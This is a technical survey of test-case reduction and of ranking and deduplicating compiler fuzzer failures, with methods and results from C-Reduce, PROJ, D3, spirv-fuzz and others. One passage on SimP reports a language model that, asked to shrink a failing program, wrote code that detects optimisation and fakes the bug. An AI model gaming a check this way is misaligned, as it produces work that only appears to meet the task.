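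Across 50 programs, LPR's results were smaller than those of Vulcan, an extension of Perses, by 24.93% on C, 4.47% on Rust and 11.71% on JavaScript. On C, LPR matched C-Reduce only when Vulcan was run on LPR's output.

PROJ, a newer tool described in *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lets a language model choose its own edits. The model gives a reason for each edit, submits the edited program and is told whether it still triggers the bug. In one program, the model found that a field always held 165, so it simplified a test of that field and another to a test of the other alone. This and further simplifications left 49 tokens, compared with 109 for Perses, 82 for LPR and 68 for C-Reduce. A second model turns successful edits into fixed rules that later reductions can apply without calling a model.

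In tests on 90 programs, PROJ's output was 39.0 per cent smaller than the best competing reducer's on C, 36.0 per cent smaller on Rust and 38.9 per cent smaller on JavaScript. Its developers made these measurements themselves, and they believe PROJ is the first reducer to beat C-Reduce on C. Most results in this field are also measured by the tool's own developers.

PROJ accepts no edit until an ordinary program has run the check. *SimP* (2026) shows why this matters. It gave a model a program that GCC 10.1.0 miscompiled and asked for a smaller one, with little guidance. In one attempt, the model wrote a program that tests whether the compiler is optimising and gives a different result if so. A correct compiler would produce the same difference, so the program doesn't show the bug. The check rejected it, but a check that only compared the outputs at two optimisation levels would have accepted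 it.

### Writing the interestingness test

Any reducer will exploit such gaps in its check, whether or not it uses a language model. Some users have compared C-Reduce to the sorcerer's apprentice, because it follows its criteria exactly and is likely to find any loophole in them. Regehr notes that it is easy to write a check that accepts an empty file.

The check is usually a short script that returns 0 for an interesting input and another number for anything else. Regehr recommends asking the quickest questions, and those most likely to fail, first. For a wrong-code bug, a script could do this:

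1. Compile the candidate with an ordinary compiler and reject it if it doesn't compile or if a warning reliably signals undefined behaviour.
2. Build it with the suspect compiler and with a trusted one, run both executables, and reject it if either takes too long.
3. Reject it unless the two outputs differ in the way that indicates the bug.
4. Run the slow checker for undefined behaviour on what remains.

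Tratt (2026), in *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools*, gives an example of step 3. His C program prints the right value in one configuration and a wrong value in another. If he checked only that the two outputs differ, the reducer could end up with an unimportant difference. He therefore requires the first configuration to print the original correct value and the second to print something else. This makes a misleading result much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

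The time limit in step 2 matters because a reducer can delete a line such as `i-=1` and make a loop run forever. Tratt says this is almost always why a reduction stops making progress. A 60-second limit on a program that normally runs for a tenth of a second greatly slows the search, so he sets the limit at a second or two for very fast programs and at one and a half to two times the original running time for slower ones.

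### Failures that appear only in some runs

Tratt's example of an unreliable failure is a program that divides by zero in about a third of its runs. He compares two checks, each of which runs a candidate three times. One accepts the candidate if it fails at least once, and the other only if it fails every time. The chance of acceptance depends on how often the candidate fails:

| Candidate fails in | Accepted if it fails at least once in three runs | Accepted if it fails in all three runs |
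|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 27% | 0.1% |
| 33% of runs | 70% | 3.6% |
| 90% of runs | 99.9% | 73% |
| every run | 100% | 100% |

The lenient check lets the search start, but it also accepts candidates that fail less often than the original. A reducer that tries thousands of candidates will find many of these, and Tratt has often seen a failure become less reliable as the reduction proceeds. The strict check prevents most of this, but it usually rejects the original input, and Shrink Ray, the reducer he uses, then will not start.

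He begins with the lenient check and occasionally looks at the current result. If the failure has become more frequent, he switches to the strict check. With luck, the reducer removes the source of randomness, and the failure then happens in every run. He calls the method "crude but effective", and his evidence is his own debugging experience.

He also describes a way to avoid switching by hand. The check stores the best value found so far for some quantity besides length, and rejects any candidate that does worse. While debugging yk, a compiler he works on, he had a crash with a 40,000-line log, too long to follow. He made the check reject any input whose log was longer than the shortest one so far. The reduced input came out slightly larger, but its log was only about 10,100 lines, and he found the bug within half an hour. This method could also keep the failure rate from falling, although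 his version isn't safe when the reducer runs several checks at once.

### Slippage

Even a reduced program that is valid and fails in every run may trigger a different bug from the original, a problem called slippage. Testers normally don't notice slippage because they don't know which bug either program triggers. Chen and colleagues could count the cases of slippage because they had worked out which bug caused each of their failing tests.

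A test slips when its reduced version triggers a different bug from the original. There was one clear case among the 2,501 tests that crashed GCC, where the original and the reduced test both caused a segmentation fault (an illegal memory access) but triggered different bugs. Where a test triggered two bugs at once, the reduced version still triggered one of them. Of the 1,298 wrong-code tests for GCC, 15 slipped (1.2 per cent), compared with 23 per cent of the reduced tests for SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine.

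The researchers suggest that a second bug can "hijack" the search. A reducer looks for smaller programs that still fail, and if it finds one that fails because of a different bug, it continues from there. This should happen more often in systems with more bugs. The researchers describe GCC 4.3.0 as solid and mature, whereas SpiderMonkey 1.6 had many bugs in basic language features.

Their data fit this hypothesis but can't confirm it, because the two systems differed in other ways too. The JavaScript tests came from a different fuzzer, went through a different reducer and had less informative error messages. GCC's 11 crash bugs produced 11 messages that matched them almost one to one, while SpiderMonkey's failures produced 300 different outputs and only four of its 28 bugs had an output of their own. Less informative messages make it easier for reduction to slip to another bug unnoticed.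 But reduction seldom slipped on GCC's wrong-code bugs, which produce no error message at all, so the number of bugs within the reducer's reach seems to matter more than the quality of the messages.

Slippage does little harm to a tester who only wants some bug to report, but it matters more when the aim is to list every bug. A program can slip from a rare bug to one that is easier to trigger, and the rare bug may vanish from the collection if only one or two tests triggered it. The tester can guard against this by keeping the original inputs.

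The usual way to prevent slippage is to make the check more specific. For crashes, Regehr and colleagues required each candidate to produce the original error message. Hypothesis requires the same type of error from the same line of code. The tool in *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) is stricter. It tests compilers that keep information between calls, so each test is a sequence of calls, and it accepts a shorter sequence only if the same call exposes the bug under the same settings and with the same symptoms. But a strict check can also reject good reductions. Two of the GCC crash bugs each produced two different messages, so requiring one of them would have rejected programs that triggered the right bug.

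Wrong-code bugs have no such fingerprint. For these, Regehr and colleagues suggest fixing the bug that the reduced program shows and then running the original again. If the original still fails, there is another bug to find. MacIver describes how Hypothesis saves effort in that case. It records every successful reduction step and replays the steps when the test runs again. If the reduction had slipped to a bug that someone has since fixed, it resumes from the point where it slipped.

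### When the check asks only "pass or fail"

Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SEDCoT*, when they used a language model to translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into C. They compared each translation's output with the original program's, and the model tried to repair any translation that differed. To make repairs easier, they used delta debugging to shorten the inputs that caused the differences.

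Reduction can replace an input that triggers one bug with an input that triggers another. Suppose a program crashes on "abc" because of one bug and on "ab" because of another, but handles "a" correctly. A reducer that checks only whether the program fails will shorten "abc" to "ab" and stop there. If a model is then given only "ab" to repair the program, it fixes only that bug, and the program still crashes on "abc".

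The system delays reduction until just before the last round. In the first rounds the model receives the full inputs, so it has a chance to repair each bug in its original form. The system then shortens the remaining failing inputs and removes duplicates. A short input can now be a strong clue. If one shrinks to an empty string, the usual cause is that COBOL initializes variables automatically and the C translation doesn't. An empty result is therefore a real finding here, although in other settings it often means that the check has a loophole.

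The researchers tested the system with and without delta debugging, using four language models and 319 COBOL programs. They ran each translation on 500 test inputs. With reduction, the average share of inputs that translations handled correctly was 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini it rose from 58.6 to 71.8 per cent. Reduction therefore helped in the last round, but the comparison doesn't show how much damage it would have done in the first round, because no version of the system reduced inputs that early.

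## How can failures be ranked so that distinct faults come first?

Reduction shortens failing tests, but there can still be thousands of them, and most repeat the same few bugs. Chen and colleagues defined the *fuzzer taming problem* as ranking a large collection of failing tests so that tests for different bugs come early. If the collection contains *N* bugs, each of the first *N* tests in a perfect ranking triggers a different one. Tests for bugs that the user has already flagged as unwanted should come late.

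The researchers took the idea of ranking from tools that search source code for likely errors, which often rank their warnings. Their ranking assumes that the more alike two tests are, or the more alike the compiler's behaviour on them, the more likely their failures are to share a cause.

A *distance function* expresses this likeness as a number, which is small for similar tests and large for dissimilar ones.

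### Furthest point first

The researchers used a distance function to order the tests by a method called *furthest point first* (FPF). It starts with one test, then repeatedly adds the test least like those already on the list, meaning the one whose nearest neighbour on the list is farthest away.

Suppose five tests lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 10 and 20, and the distance between two tests is the gap between their positions. Starting from 0, FPF proceeds as follows:

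| List so far | Distance from each remaining test to the nearest listed test | Added next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 for test 1; 2 for test 2; 10 for test 10; 20 for test 20 | 20 |
| 0, 20 | 1 for test 1; 2 for test 2; 10 for test 10 | 10 |
| 0, 20, 10 | 1 for test 1; 2 for test 2 | 2 |
| 0, 20, 10, 2 | 1 for test 1 | 1 |

The final order is 0, 20, 10, 2, 1. If tests 0, 1 and 2 come from one bug, and tests 10 and 20 each come from a separate bug, the first three tests cover all three bugs. Three tests picked at random would cover all the bugs 30 per cent of the time.

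After adding a test to the ranking, the program only has to compare the remaining tests with that one. Ranking *n* tests therefore requires computing *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances, or about 812,000 for the 1,275 reduced wrong-code tests for GCC. With one of the faster distance functions, the ranking took about four seconds.

Pei, Christi and colleagues explain in *Taming a Fuzzer Using Delta Debugging Trails* why FPF suits this problem. The tester doesn't know how many bugs there are or how many tests each one caused, so the best available strategy is to keep the listed tests as far apart as possible. Tests that are further apart are more likely to have different causes. If the distance function doesn't reflect causes, however, FPF will list varied tests for the same bug.

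### Measuring how unlike two tests are

Chen's group couldn't know in advance what would trigger a compiler bug. One bug might need a C structure with a particular sequence of fields, and another might need so many local variables that the processor runs out of registers. So they built several distance functions and tried them individually and in combination.

*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Turning `x+1` into `x-y` takes two replacements. Dividing by the length of the longer text, here three characters, gives 2/3. This division keeps long texts from counting as very different just because they are long. The researchers measured edit distance between the tests themselves, between the messages the compiler printed as it crashed, and between reports from the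 memory-error detector Valgrind.

Another approach counts the tokens in each test. For example, a reduced JavaScript test consisting of the line `__proto__=__parent__` followed by `new Error(this)` has eight tokens. Each test becomes a list of counts, with one entry for every token that occurs in some of the tests but not in all. The distance between two tests is the Euclidean distance between their lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

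Raw counts would give too much weight to tokens that appear almost everywhere. The researchers therefore used *tf-idf* weights, which are common in text search. The weight is the product of two numbers:

- term frequency, which is the token's share of all the tokens in this test
- inverse document frequency, which is the logarithm of the total number of tests divided by the number that contain the token

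For example, `int` might appear in 900 of 1,000 tests and `while` in 10. If a 20-token test contains `int` four times and `while` once, the weight of `int` is 0.2 × ln(1000/900), or about 0.02, and that of `while` is 0.05 × ln(1000/10), or about 0.23. The rarer token has about eleven times the weight, although it occurs a quarter as often in the test.

*Coverage* describes what the compiler did with a test. Function coverage records how many times each of the compiler's functions ran while it compiled the test, and line coverage does the same for each line. Straight-line distance and tf-idf weights apply here too, so a function that runs on every test gets zero weight. Coverage can help because, in Regehr's example, two C programs that trigger a bug in the code for running out of registers may look nothing alike, but the compiler runs that code on both.

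For C, the researchers also wrote a detector for 45 more features that they guessed might be linked to bugs, such as structures with unusual layouts and obvious divisions by zero. It showed no benefit on wrong-code bugs.

### Finding the true cause of each failure

Judging a ranking requires knowing which bug each test triggers. The researchers planned to build, for each of the 74 bugs in GCC and SpiderMonkey, a copy of the program with only that bug fixed. A script could then run every test on every copy and record which fix changed the outcome.

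They managed this for only some of the bugs. For each bug, they searched later versions for the change that made the failure disappear. Some changes were small, clearly repaired the flaw and could be transplanted into the old version. Others only kept the faulty code from running, or altered tens of thousands of lines. Where they couldn't build a clean copy, they grouped the tests roughly by the revision that fixed them, then inspected each by hand to decide what caused its failure.

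The resulting labels depend partly on judgement. Holmes and Groce later reused the collection in *Causal Distance-Metric-Based Assistance for Debugging After Compiler Fuzzing*. They believed its 28 SpiderMonkey bugs were correct but could be reasonably certain of the patch for only eight.

### How much the ranking helped

A *bug discovery curve* plots the number of distinct bugs a reader has seen against the number of tests read. With a perfect ranking, the curve rises by one bug per test until every bug has been seen. For comparison, Chen's group also drew the average curve over 10,000 random orderings of the tests. The table gives the best result for each collection of reduced tests, with exact copies removed.

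| Collection | Tests | Bugs | Best distance function | Speed-up over random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC crashes | 704 | 11 | Edit distance on test text plus crash message | 32 times |
| SpiderMonkey | 1,749 | 28 | Edit distance on test text plus failure output | 4.6 times |
| GCC wrong code | 1,275 | 35 | Function coverage | 2.6 times |

The speed-up compares how many tests a person must read to see every bug. For GCC crashes, seeing every bug took 491 tests on average in random order and 15 in ranked order. For wrong-code bugs, the number fell from 1,204 to 460.

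The speed-up was largest for GCC's crashes, the easiest collection, where a tester could do nearly as well by sorting the crash messages. It was smallest for wrong-code bugs, which produce no message to sort by.

Few people would read 460 tests, so the start of the curve matters more than the end. The first 15 SpiderMonkey tests in ranked order covered 11 bugs, compared with about five in random order. Regehr estimates that a reader who inspects 10 or 15 ranked tests will see about twice as many bugs as one who reads in random order.

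For wrong-code bugs, the best distance function depended on how far down the ranked tests the reader went. The middle column of this table gives the running total of bugs seen after each test, averaged over the first 50 tests and calculated from the area under each curve.

| Order of GCC wrong-code tests | Average bugs seen over the first 50 tests | Tests needed to see all 35 bugs |
|---|---|---|
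| Perfect ranking | 23.1 | 35 |
| FPF, line coverage | 9.8 | 894 |
| FPF, function coverage | 9.2 | 460 |
| FPF, token counts | 8.5 | 934 |
| FPF, edit distance on test text | 6.4 | 500 |
| Random order | 4.9 | 1,204 |

Line coverage was slightly better for the first 50 tests, but it needed almost twice as many tests as function coverage to reach the last bug. Every FPF ranking beat random order in both columns, although all were far from perfect.

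Chen's group could choose the best distance function only because they already knew which bug caused each failure. A tester with a new collection doesn't know this, so Holmes and Groce object that the study gives little guidance on which function to use. The choice mattered more for some collections than others. On GCC crashes, 58 of the 63 distance functions revealed every bug within 90 tests, but on SpiderMonkey, seven did worse than random order. Chen's group tentatively recommended edit distance on the test and the compiler's output when the test reduces well and the compiler prints something. They found coverage much more valuable for wrong-code bugs than for crashes.

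Later studies confirmed that wrong-code bugs remain difficult to rank. Zhou and colleagues, who propose a rival tool, BugLens, tested function coverage on 1,235 of the GCC wrong-code tests, which triggered 29 bugs. The first 100 tests in the ranking covered 22 of the bugs on average, and a reader had to go through about 490 tests to see all 29. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who built another rival tool, D3, judged the 2013 method ineffective on compiler bugs that give no visible sign.

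### Why the tests need reducing first

Reduction helps the ranking partly by making duplicates identical. C-Reduce replaces names, constants and types with standard ones where it can, so two different programs that trigger the same bug may shrink to the same text. After reduction, 1,797 of the 2,501 tests that crashed GCC were copies of others, which left 704. Only 23 of the 1,298 wrong-code tests became copies. The JavaScript reducer removed 854 of 2,603 tests in the same way.

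Reduction also removes code that has nothing to do with the bug. Unreduced JavaScript tests averaged over 100 KB, and the reduced ones 68 bytes. In a 100 KB program, nearly all the tokens and most of the functions that run are irrelevant to the failure, so distances between such programs mostly measure accidental differences.

To measure the effect, Chen's group ranked the 2,603 unreduced JavaScript tests with 27 distance functions. The quickest needed 2,276 tests to reveal every bug, 13 per cent fewer than the 2,603 needed in random order. Over the whole curve, 19 of the 27 did worse than random order, including every one that used coverage, although coverage had worked fairly well on the reduced tests. The researchers concluded that taming a fuzzer without a good reducer is "inadvisable". They had no matching results for GCC because the line-coverage data for unreduced tests filled their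 disks.

However, reducing every test takes far longer than ranking them, and ranking cannot recover a rare bug that the collection has lost to slippage.

A reducer also produces many intermediate tests that still fail. Pei and colleagues kept up to ten of these for each SpiderMonkey test, discarding those more than four times as long as the final version. They measured the distance between two original tests as the average distance between all pairs of their reduced versions. This put more bugs among the first tests in the ranking than using only the final versions did, but using only the final versions did better later in the list. The extra versions may therefore suit someone who will read only a few tests.

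### Why clustering missed the rare bugs

An alternative is *clustering*, which sorts tests into groups of similar ones and shows the reader one test from each. Chen's group tried this before FPF. They used X-means, which chooses the number of groups itself, and took the test closest to the centre of each group to represent it. They ranked these representatives by how tightly packed each group was and how far it lay from the others. They also tried grouping the tests separately by several features and preferring representatives that appeared in more than one grouping.

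Clustering did worse than FPF on all three collections. On GCC's wrong-code tests, it never found more than 20 of the 35 bugs, and the few runs that found 20 did so more slowly than random order. On SpiderMonkey, it always missed at least three bugs. Clustering also took much longer to run. With function coverage of the wrong-code tests, FPF took 4 seconds and X-means clustering took 1,046.

The researchers suspect that rare bugs explain the difference. Failures are spread so unevenly over the bugs that a collection contains a few large crowds of tests and many lone ones. Suppose that 1,000 tests for a common bug are spread evenly between positions 0 and 4, and the only test for a rare bug is at 20. X-means belongs to a family of methods that group tests so that the total squared distance between tests and the centre of their group is small. With two groups, this total is smallest, at about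 620, when the crowd is split in half and the lone test joins the nearer half. Keeping the crowd whole and giving the lone test its own group gives about 1,330. FPF, starting anywhere in the crowd, would list the lone test second.

X-means can make more than two groups, up to 300 in these experiments, so the example shows only a tendency. Clustering worked best on GCC crashes, less well on SpiderMonkey and worst on wrong code, and the researchers note that the number of rare bugs increased in the same order, which supports the explanation. Regehr also suspected that the software was smoothing over outliers, though he says the group never proved it. The comparison covers only one clustering method, and he says another might do better. Holmes and Groce later tried X-means with their own distance measure and again found FPF better.

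FPF has the opposite weakness, because it puts any unusual test near the top, even one that is unusual for reasons unrelated to its bug. This wastes the time needed to read one test, which is usually less serious than never seeing a bug.

A tester who wants groups can get them from FPF by stopping early and assigning each remaining test to the nearest test already ranked. In the example with five tests, stopping after ranking 0, 20 and 10 gives the groups {0, 1, 2}, {20} and {10}.

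### Pushing known bugs down the list

To keep known bugs from filling the top of the list, Chen's group put examples of them on the list before ranking the other tests, which they called *seeding*. FPF then picks the test that is least like any of the known examples. In the five-test example, if the reader has already flagged test 0 as a known bug, the remaining tests are ranked 20, 10, 2, 1, with tests 2 and 1 last because they resemble test 0.

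The researchers tried this on SpiderMonkey by treating half the bugs as known and seeding the list with up to five tests for each. They repeated this with 100 random choices of known bugs. On average, seeding revealed new bugs faster than discarding the same examples and running FPF on the rest, but slower than an ideal filter that removed every test for a known bug. Results for GCC were similar, though slightly worse for wrong-code bugs.

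Seeding the ranking with known bugs moves similar tests down the list without deleting them, so a test wrongly matched to a known bug can still be found. But a new bug whose tests resemble those for a known one will also rank low, and a reader who stops early may miss it. The researchers thought that a program trained to recognise the known bugs might do better.

### Comparing tests by the changes that make them pass

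Two tests can differ in text and coverage for reasons unrelated to the bug, so Holmes and Groce compared failing tests by which changes to the compiler make them pass. They used *mutants*, which are copies of the compiler with one small change each, such as a deleted statement or a reversed condition. If the same change makes two failing tests pass, the tests probably share a cause. The change need not repair the bug, and often it only switches off the optimisation that contains it. They ignored any mutant that made a previously passing test fail.

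Some mutants are uninformative because they switch off all optimisation and so make almost every test pass. To allow for this, the distance function considers every mutant that makes either test pass. It is the Jaccard distance, which is the number of mutants that make exactly one of the two tests pass, divided by the number that make at least one pass.

An example from their later work uses a toy compiler with three bugs, each in a different optimisation, and five relevant mutants. Mutant A switches off all optimisation, B switches off only the two more advanced optimisations, and C, D and E each delete the faulty statement behind a different bug.

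| Failing test | Mutants that make it pass |
|---|---|
| Test 1 | A, C |
| Test 2 | A, B, D |
| Test 3 | A, B, E |

Tests 1 and 2 have four mutants between them and share only A, so their distance is 3/4. Tests 2 and 3 also have four between them but share A and B, so their distance is 2/4. If FPF starts from test 2, it lists test 1 before test 3.

Among GCC's wrong-code tests, two tests picked at random had the same cause 39 per cent of the time. This rose to 68.5 per cent if a mutant made both pass, and fell to 19 per cent if it made only one pass. Excluding bugs with only one test, a test's nearest neighbour had the same cause in 99.3 per cent of cases when distance was based on mutants, and in 92.2 per cent when it was based on function coverage.

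The ranking itself improved only modestly. By a standard score for how early a list reveals faults, the mutant distance beat the best earlier distance function by about 2 per cent on SpiderMonkey and 6 per cent on GCC's wrong-code bugs. But the best earlier function was picked from more than 16, separately for each collection and with the answers already known, whereas the mutant distance was the same for both. This answers the paper's own objection to the 2013 study, although only on two of the same collections.

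The method requires a great deal of computing. Holmes and Groce made 377,679 mutants of GCC, of which only 3,232 made any failing test pass. Running the tests took nearly 24 days of machine time, which many machines could share, and building the mutated compilers took even longer. Their longer study, *Using mutants to help developers distinguish and debug (compiler) faults*, describes a version that needs less computing and worked slightly better. It keeps only the mutants that delete a statement or reverse a condition, which removed 68 per cent of the mutants for SpiderMonkey and 73 per cent for GCC. In each case, the first 50 tests then revealed two more bugs.

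They also tried the method on Fuzzgoat, a small C program with four planted bugs, using 38 crashing inputs that a fuzzer had classified as distinct. Testing the mutants and computing the distances took just over ten minutes. The first five inputs in the resulting ranking always triggered all four bugs between them, whichever input came first, whereas a ranking by line coverage needed 18 inputs to guarantee this. Line coverage was slightly better for a reader who would look at only three inputs.

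Holmes and Groce suggest that a reader stop after five to ten tests in a row without a new bug. With the mutant distance, a reader who stops after ten such tests sees 19 of SpiderMonkey's 28 bugs, against 17 with the best earlier distance function. On GCC's wrong-code tests, the same reader sees 18 of 27 bugs in 25 tests with the mutant distance, or 20 in 45 tests with function coverage. Even in the best of these cases, the reader misses about a quarter of the bugs, so ten tests in a row without a new bug are weak evidence that none remain.

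## What shows that two failures have the same cause?

Ranking by distance depends on a guess about which failures share a cause. Testers can base that guess on evidence such as text, coverage, the message a crash prints, or the compiler revision at which a test began to fail.

The usual standard for judging these signals is the fix. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) treats two crashing inputs as the same bug if a single minimal fix stops both from crashing. A tester with new failures can't apply this standard because nobody has written the fixes yet, and so has to guess from the failures themselves. The guess can be a *wrong split*, which treats one cause as two and wastes a developer's time on a duplicate, or a *wrong merge*, which treats two causes as one and leaves one of the bugs hidden unless someone reads every test. Zhou and colleagues consider wrong merges more serious for that reason.

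### Crash messages and stack hashes

A distinctive error message is the best evidence that two failures have the same cause, as GCC's crashes showed. But many C programs crash without a message because the operating system stops them when they access memory they shouldn't. For those crashes, testers look at where in the code the program stopped.

The *call stack* lists the function that was running when the program crashed, the function that called it, and so on. A *stack hash* turns the top few entries, often three to five, into a short code, and testers treat crashes with the same code as duplicates.

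*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* shows with an example why the number of stack entries hashed matters. Functions `f` and `g` both call `format`, which has a bug that corrupts a piece of text. `format` passes the text to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. The top three entries are `output`, `prepare` and `format` whether the call came from `f` or `g`, so hashing three entries correctly groups the crashes as one bug. Hashing five entries includes `f` or `g` and splits the bug in two. If another faulty function also corrupts text before calling `prepare`, hashing only the top two entries, `output` and `prepare`, merges two different bugs.

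No single setting avoids both errors. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, reports that some tools therefore compute two hashes, a coarse one from function names alone and a fine one that adds line numbers and uses the whole stack. The survey reported no known direct test of the assumption behind all these hashes, that similar crashes have similar causes.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* checked which crashes had the same cause in one program, an old version of cxxfilt, which decodes the names in compiled C++ code. Two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, had produced 57,142 inputs that crashed it. The researchers built 812 later versions, ran every input on each, and grouped the inputs by the change that stopped the crash. They compiled each version with memory-error detectors so that a change that only hid an error didn't count as a fix. They also read each fixing change by hand,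 and split one that had imported several fixes at once into five. They traced the crashes to nine bugs, except for about a hundred inputs that still crashed the latest version or that they couldn't explain.

The table compares some of these bugs with the stack hashes of their inputs, using the top three entries.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes that also occur with other failures |
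|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Stack hashing worked perfectly for bug H, but it split bug B into 362 hashes. Over the whole collection it gave 595 hashes for nine bugs, about 66 times too many. About 16 per cent of the hashes covered more than one cause. Failures from other bugs also produced both of bug G's hashes, so a tester who kept one input per hash could have thrown away the only two inputs that triggered bug G.

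AFL's own rule for recognising duplicates did far worse. AFL counts a crash as "unique" if the run took a jump between blocks of code that no earlier crashing run took, or skipped one that all earlier crashing runs took. A run that reaches the same bug by a different path can therefore count as a new crash. AFL counted 57,044 unique crashes, 6,339 times the number of bugs.

Errors this large can reverse a comparison between tools. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, re-examined a fuzzer called MemLock, whose developers had pointed to its many unique crashes. MemLock found significantly more unique crashes than AFL on three programs, but they came from three bugs, and AFL had found four. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* acknowledges that the exact ratios for cxxfilt may not hold for other programs. It is less doubtful that the counts are too high, since a fuzzer that explores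 widely will reach the same bug by many routes.

### Removing detours from the run

If detours cause most of the splitting, a tester could remove them before comparing crashes. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that does this. It shortens the program's run, whereas ordinary reduction shortens the input. Igor alters each crashing input at random, as a fuzzer would, but keeps a variant only if it still crashes, executes less of the program, and executes no code that the original didn't. The last condition limits slippage to other bugs.

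Igor then builds a graph for each input, showing the remaining code and the jumps between its parts, and clusters the graphs by similarity. Two inputs that trigger the same bug may not shrink to exactly the same run, because the search can stop at different points, but clustering tolerates small differences. Igor sorted 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 bugs in ten programs into 48 clusters. The other methods the researchers tried produced at least ten times as many groups as there were bugs.

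With 48 clusters and 39 bugs, at least nine clusters must repeat a bug from another cluster. But we can't tell from these totals how many bugs share a cluster, and clustering missed rare bugs in the 2013 compiler experiments.

Igor also depends on a crash. When a compiler miscompiles a program, there is no call stack to examine and no point at which the compiler's run visibly went wrong.

### The changes that built the test

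How the fuzzer made a test can also suggest that two failures share a cause. *Test-Case Reduction and Deduplication Almost for Free with Transformation-Based Compiler Testing* (Donaldson, Thomson and colleagues, 2021) presents spirv-fuzz, which tests compilers for SPIR-V, a low-level language for graphics programs. spirv-fuzz starts with a working program and applies up to 2,000 small random changes that should not affect the result, such as adding a block of code that never runs or swapping a value for another that is always equal. The original and changed programs should draw the same image, so a different image points to a compiler bug.

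The tool reduces a failing test by shortening the list of changes:

1. Divide the list into chunks half its length, and working backwards from the end, try leaving out each chunk.
2. Apply the remaining changes to the original program from scratch. If the compiler still fails, discard the chunk for good.
3. When no chunk of this size can go, halve the size. Stop when no single change can go.

Some changes depend on others, so the tool skips any change whose precondition no longer holds. For example, it can't store a value in a dead block once the change that created the block has been removed. Since each remaining change preserves the program's meaning, every candidate is a valid test, and the tester doesn't need a separate checker for undefined behaviour, which hardly existed for SPIR-V. The bug report consists of two programs and the small difference between them. In one report, both programs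 had 481 instructions and differed only in an instruction not to inline a function. The median difference over 932 reductions was 8 instructions, compared with 29 for an older tool with a handwritten reducer, although the two tools had found different bugs.

The reduced list also shows which kinds of change the bug needs, and spirv-fuzz uses this to recognise duplicates. It picks the test with the fewest kinds, drops every other test that shares any kind with it, and repeats until no tests are left. Suppose there are five kinds of change and 100 failing tests. The reduced list contains only added loads and added stores in 42 tests, only the other three kinds in 35, and at least four of the five kinds in 23. The tool first picks one of the 42, which removes the rest of that group and the 23, since any four of the five kinds include added loads or added stores. It then picks one of the 35,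 and the developers get two reports.

The result depends on how the tool's designers divide changes into kinds. For example, adding a load and adding a store both insert an assignment. If either can trigger the same bug, treating them as separate kinds makes one bug look like two, so Donaldson's group advises giving them one name. Some changes, such as adding a constant, mainly make other changes possible. Nearly all tests would share a kind if these were counted, so spirv-fuzz ignores a fixed list of them.

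Wrong merges are harder to avoid, because the tool drops a test over a single shared kind. Two unrelated bugs that both need a dead block would yield one report. The evaluation used 1,467 reduced tests with 78 different crash signatures, which the researchers derived from error messages and stack traces. The tool recommended 49 tests that covered 41 signatures, so 8 tests were duplicates and 37 signatures were missed. On SwiftShader, a graphics renderer, it recommended four of 357 tests, each with a different signature, and missed ten of the 14 signatures.

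This trade-off may be reasonable for phone graphics drivers, which manufacturers seldom update. Developers see few duplicates, and the next round of testing can find the remaining bugs. But the evaluation left out miscompilations, the failures for which testers most need the method, because the researchers had no reliable way to tell which bug caused each one.

### Program, optimisations and execution together

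Comparing the compiler functions that two programs exercise can separate wrong-code failures with the same cause or group failures with different causes. Yang, Chen and colleagues give an example of each in *Silent Compiler Bug De-duplication via Three-Dimensional Analysis*. Two short reduced programs trigger the same bug in GCC 4.4.0, but one makes the compiler run 3,427 of its functions and the other 4,331. Two other reduced programs trigger different bugs in LLVM 2.8, but 98.2 per cent of the compiler functions they exercise are shared.

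Their tool, D3, looks for the part of each failure that matters, in three places:

- *The program.* D3 shrinks the test with C-Reduce and then tries single edits, such as deleting a statement, to find versions that the compiler handles correctly. The edits that cure the failure show which parts of the program cause it. D3 ranks them by how often each kind occurs and compares the rankings of two tests.
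- *The optimisations.* A setting such as `-O2` switches on dozens of separate optimisations. D3 uses delta debugging to find a minimal set with which the failure still occurs.
- *The compiler's run.* D3 gives each line of the compiler that ran during the failure a suspicion score, which is lower the more passing tests also run that line. The passing tests come from the compiler's own test suite. With one failing test, the score works out as 1/√(1 + *p*), where *p* is the number of passing tests that run the line. A line that no passing test runs scores 1, and a line that 99 of them run scores 0.1. Each function takes the score of its most suspicious line.

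These features correct both mistakes. In the GCC pair, deleting the initial value of a variable makes either program pass, both failures need only the `-ftree-fre` optimisation, and the five most suspicious functions are the same. In the LLVM pair, the most common edit that makes the program pass is the same, so the program features alone would merge the two failures. But the bugs need entirely different optimisations, and their 20 most suspicious functions are all different.

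D3 adds the three distances, weighted so that none dominates, and ranks the tests with FPF. Its developers scored each ranking by the area under its bug discovery curve over the first fifth of the tests, as a share of the ideal area. Across four collections of wrong-code failures, D3 averaged 0.86 and function coverage alone averaged 0.72. Each of D3's features alone scored about 0.75, and any two scored between 0.81 and 0.84, so all three contributed. D3 took about 46 seconds per test, compared with 1.4 seconds for function coverage alone.

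The same study tried spirv-fuzz's idea on these C programs. The programs came with no list of changes, so the researchers used the edits that made each failure disappear. On the GCC 4.3.0 collection, a reader would have had to go through 1,131 of the 1,235 tests to see all 29 bugs. The adaptation did poorly, but this is little evidence about how the idea works on tests that do come with a list.

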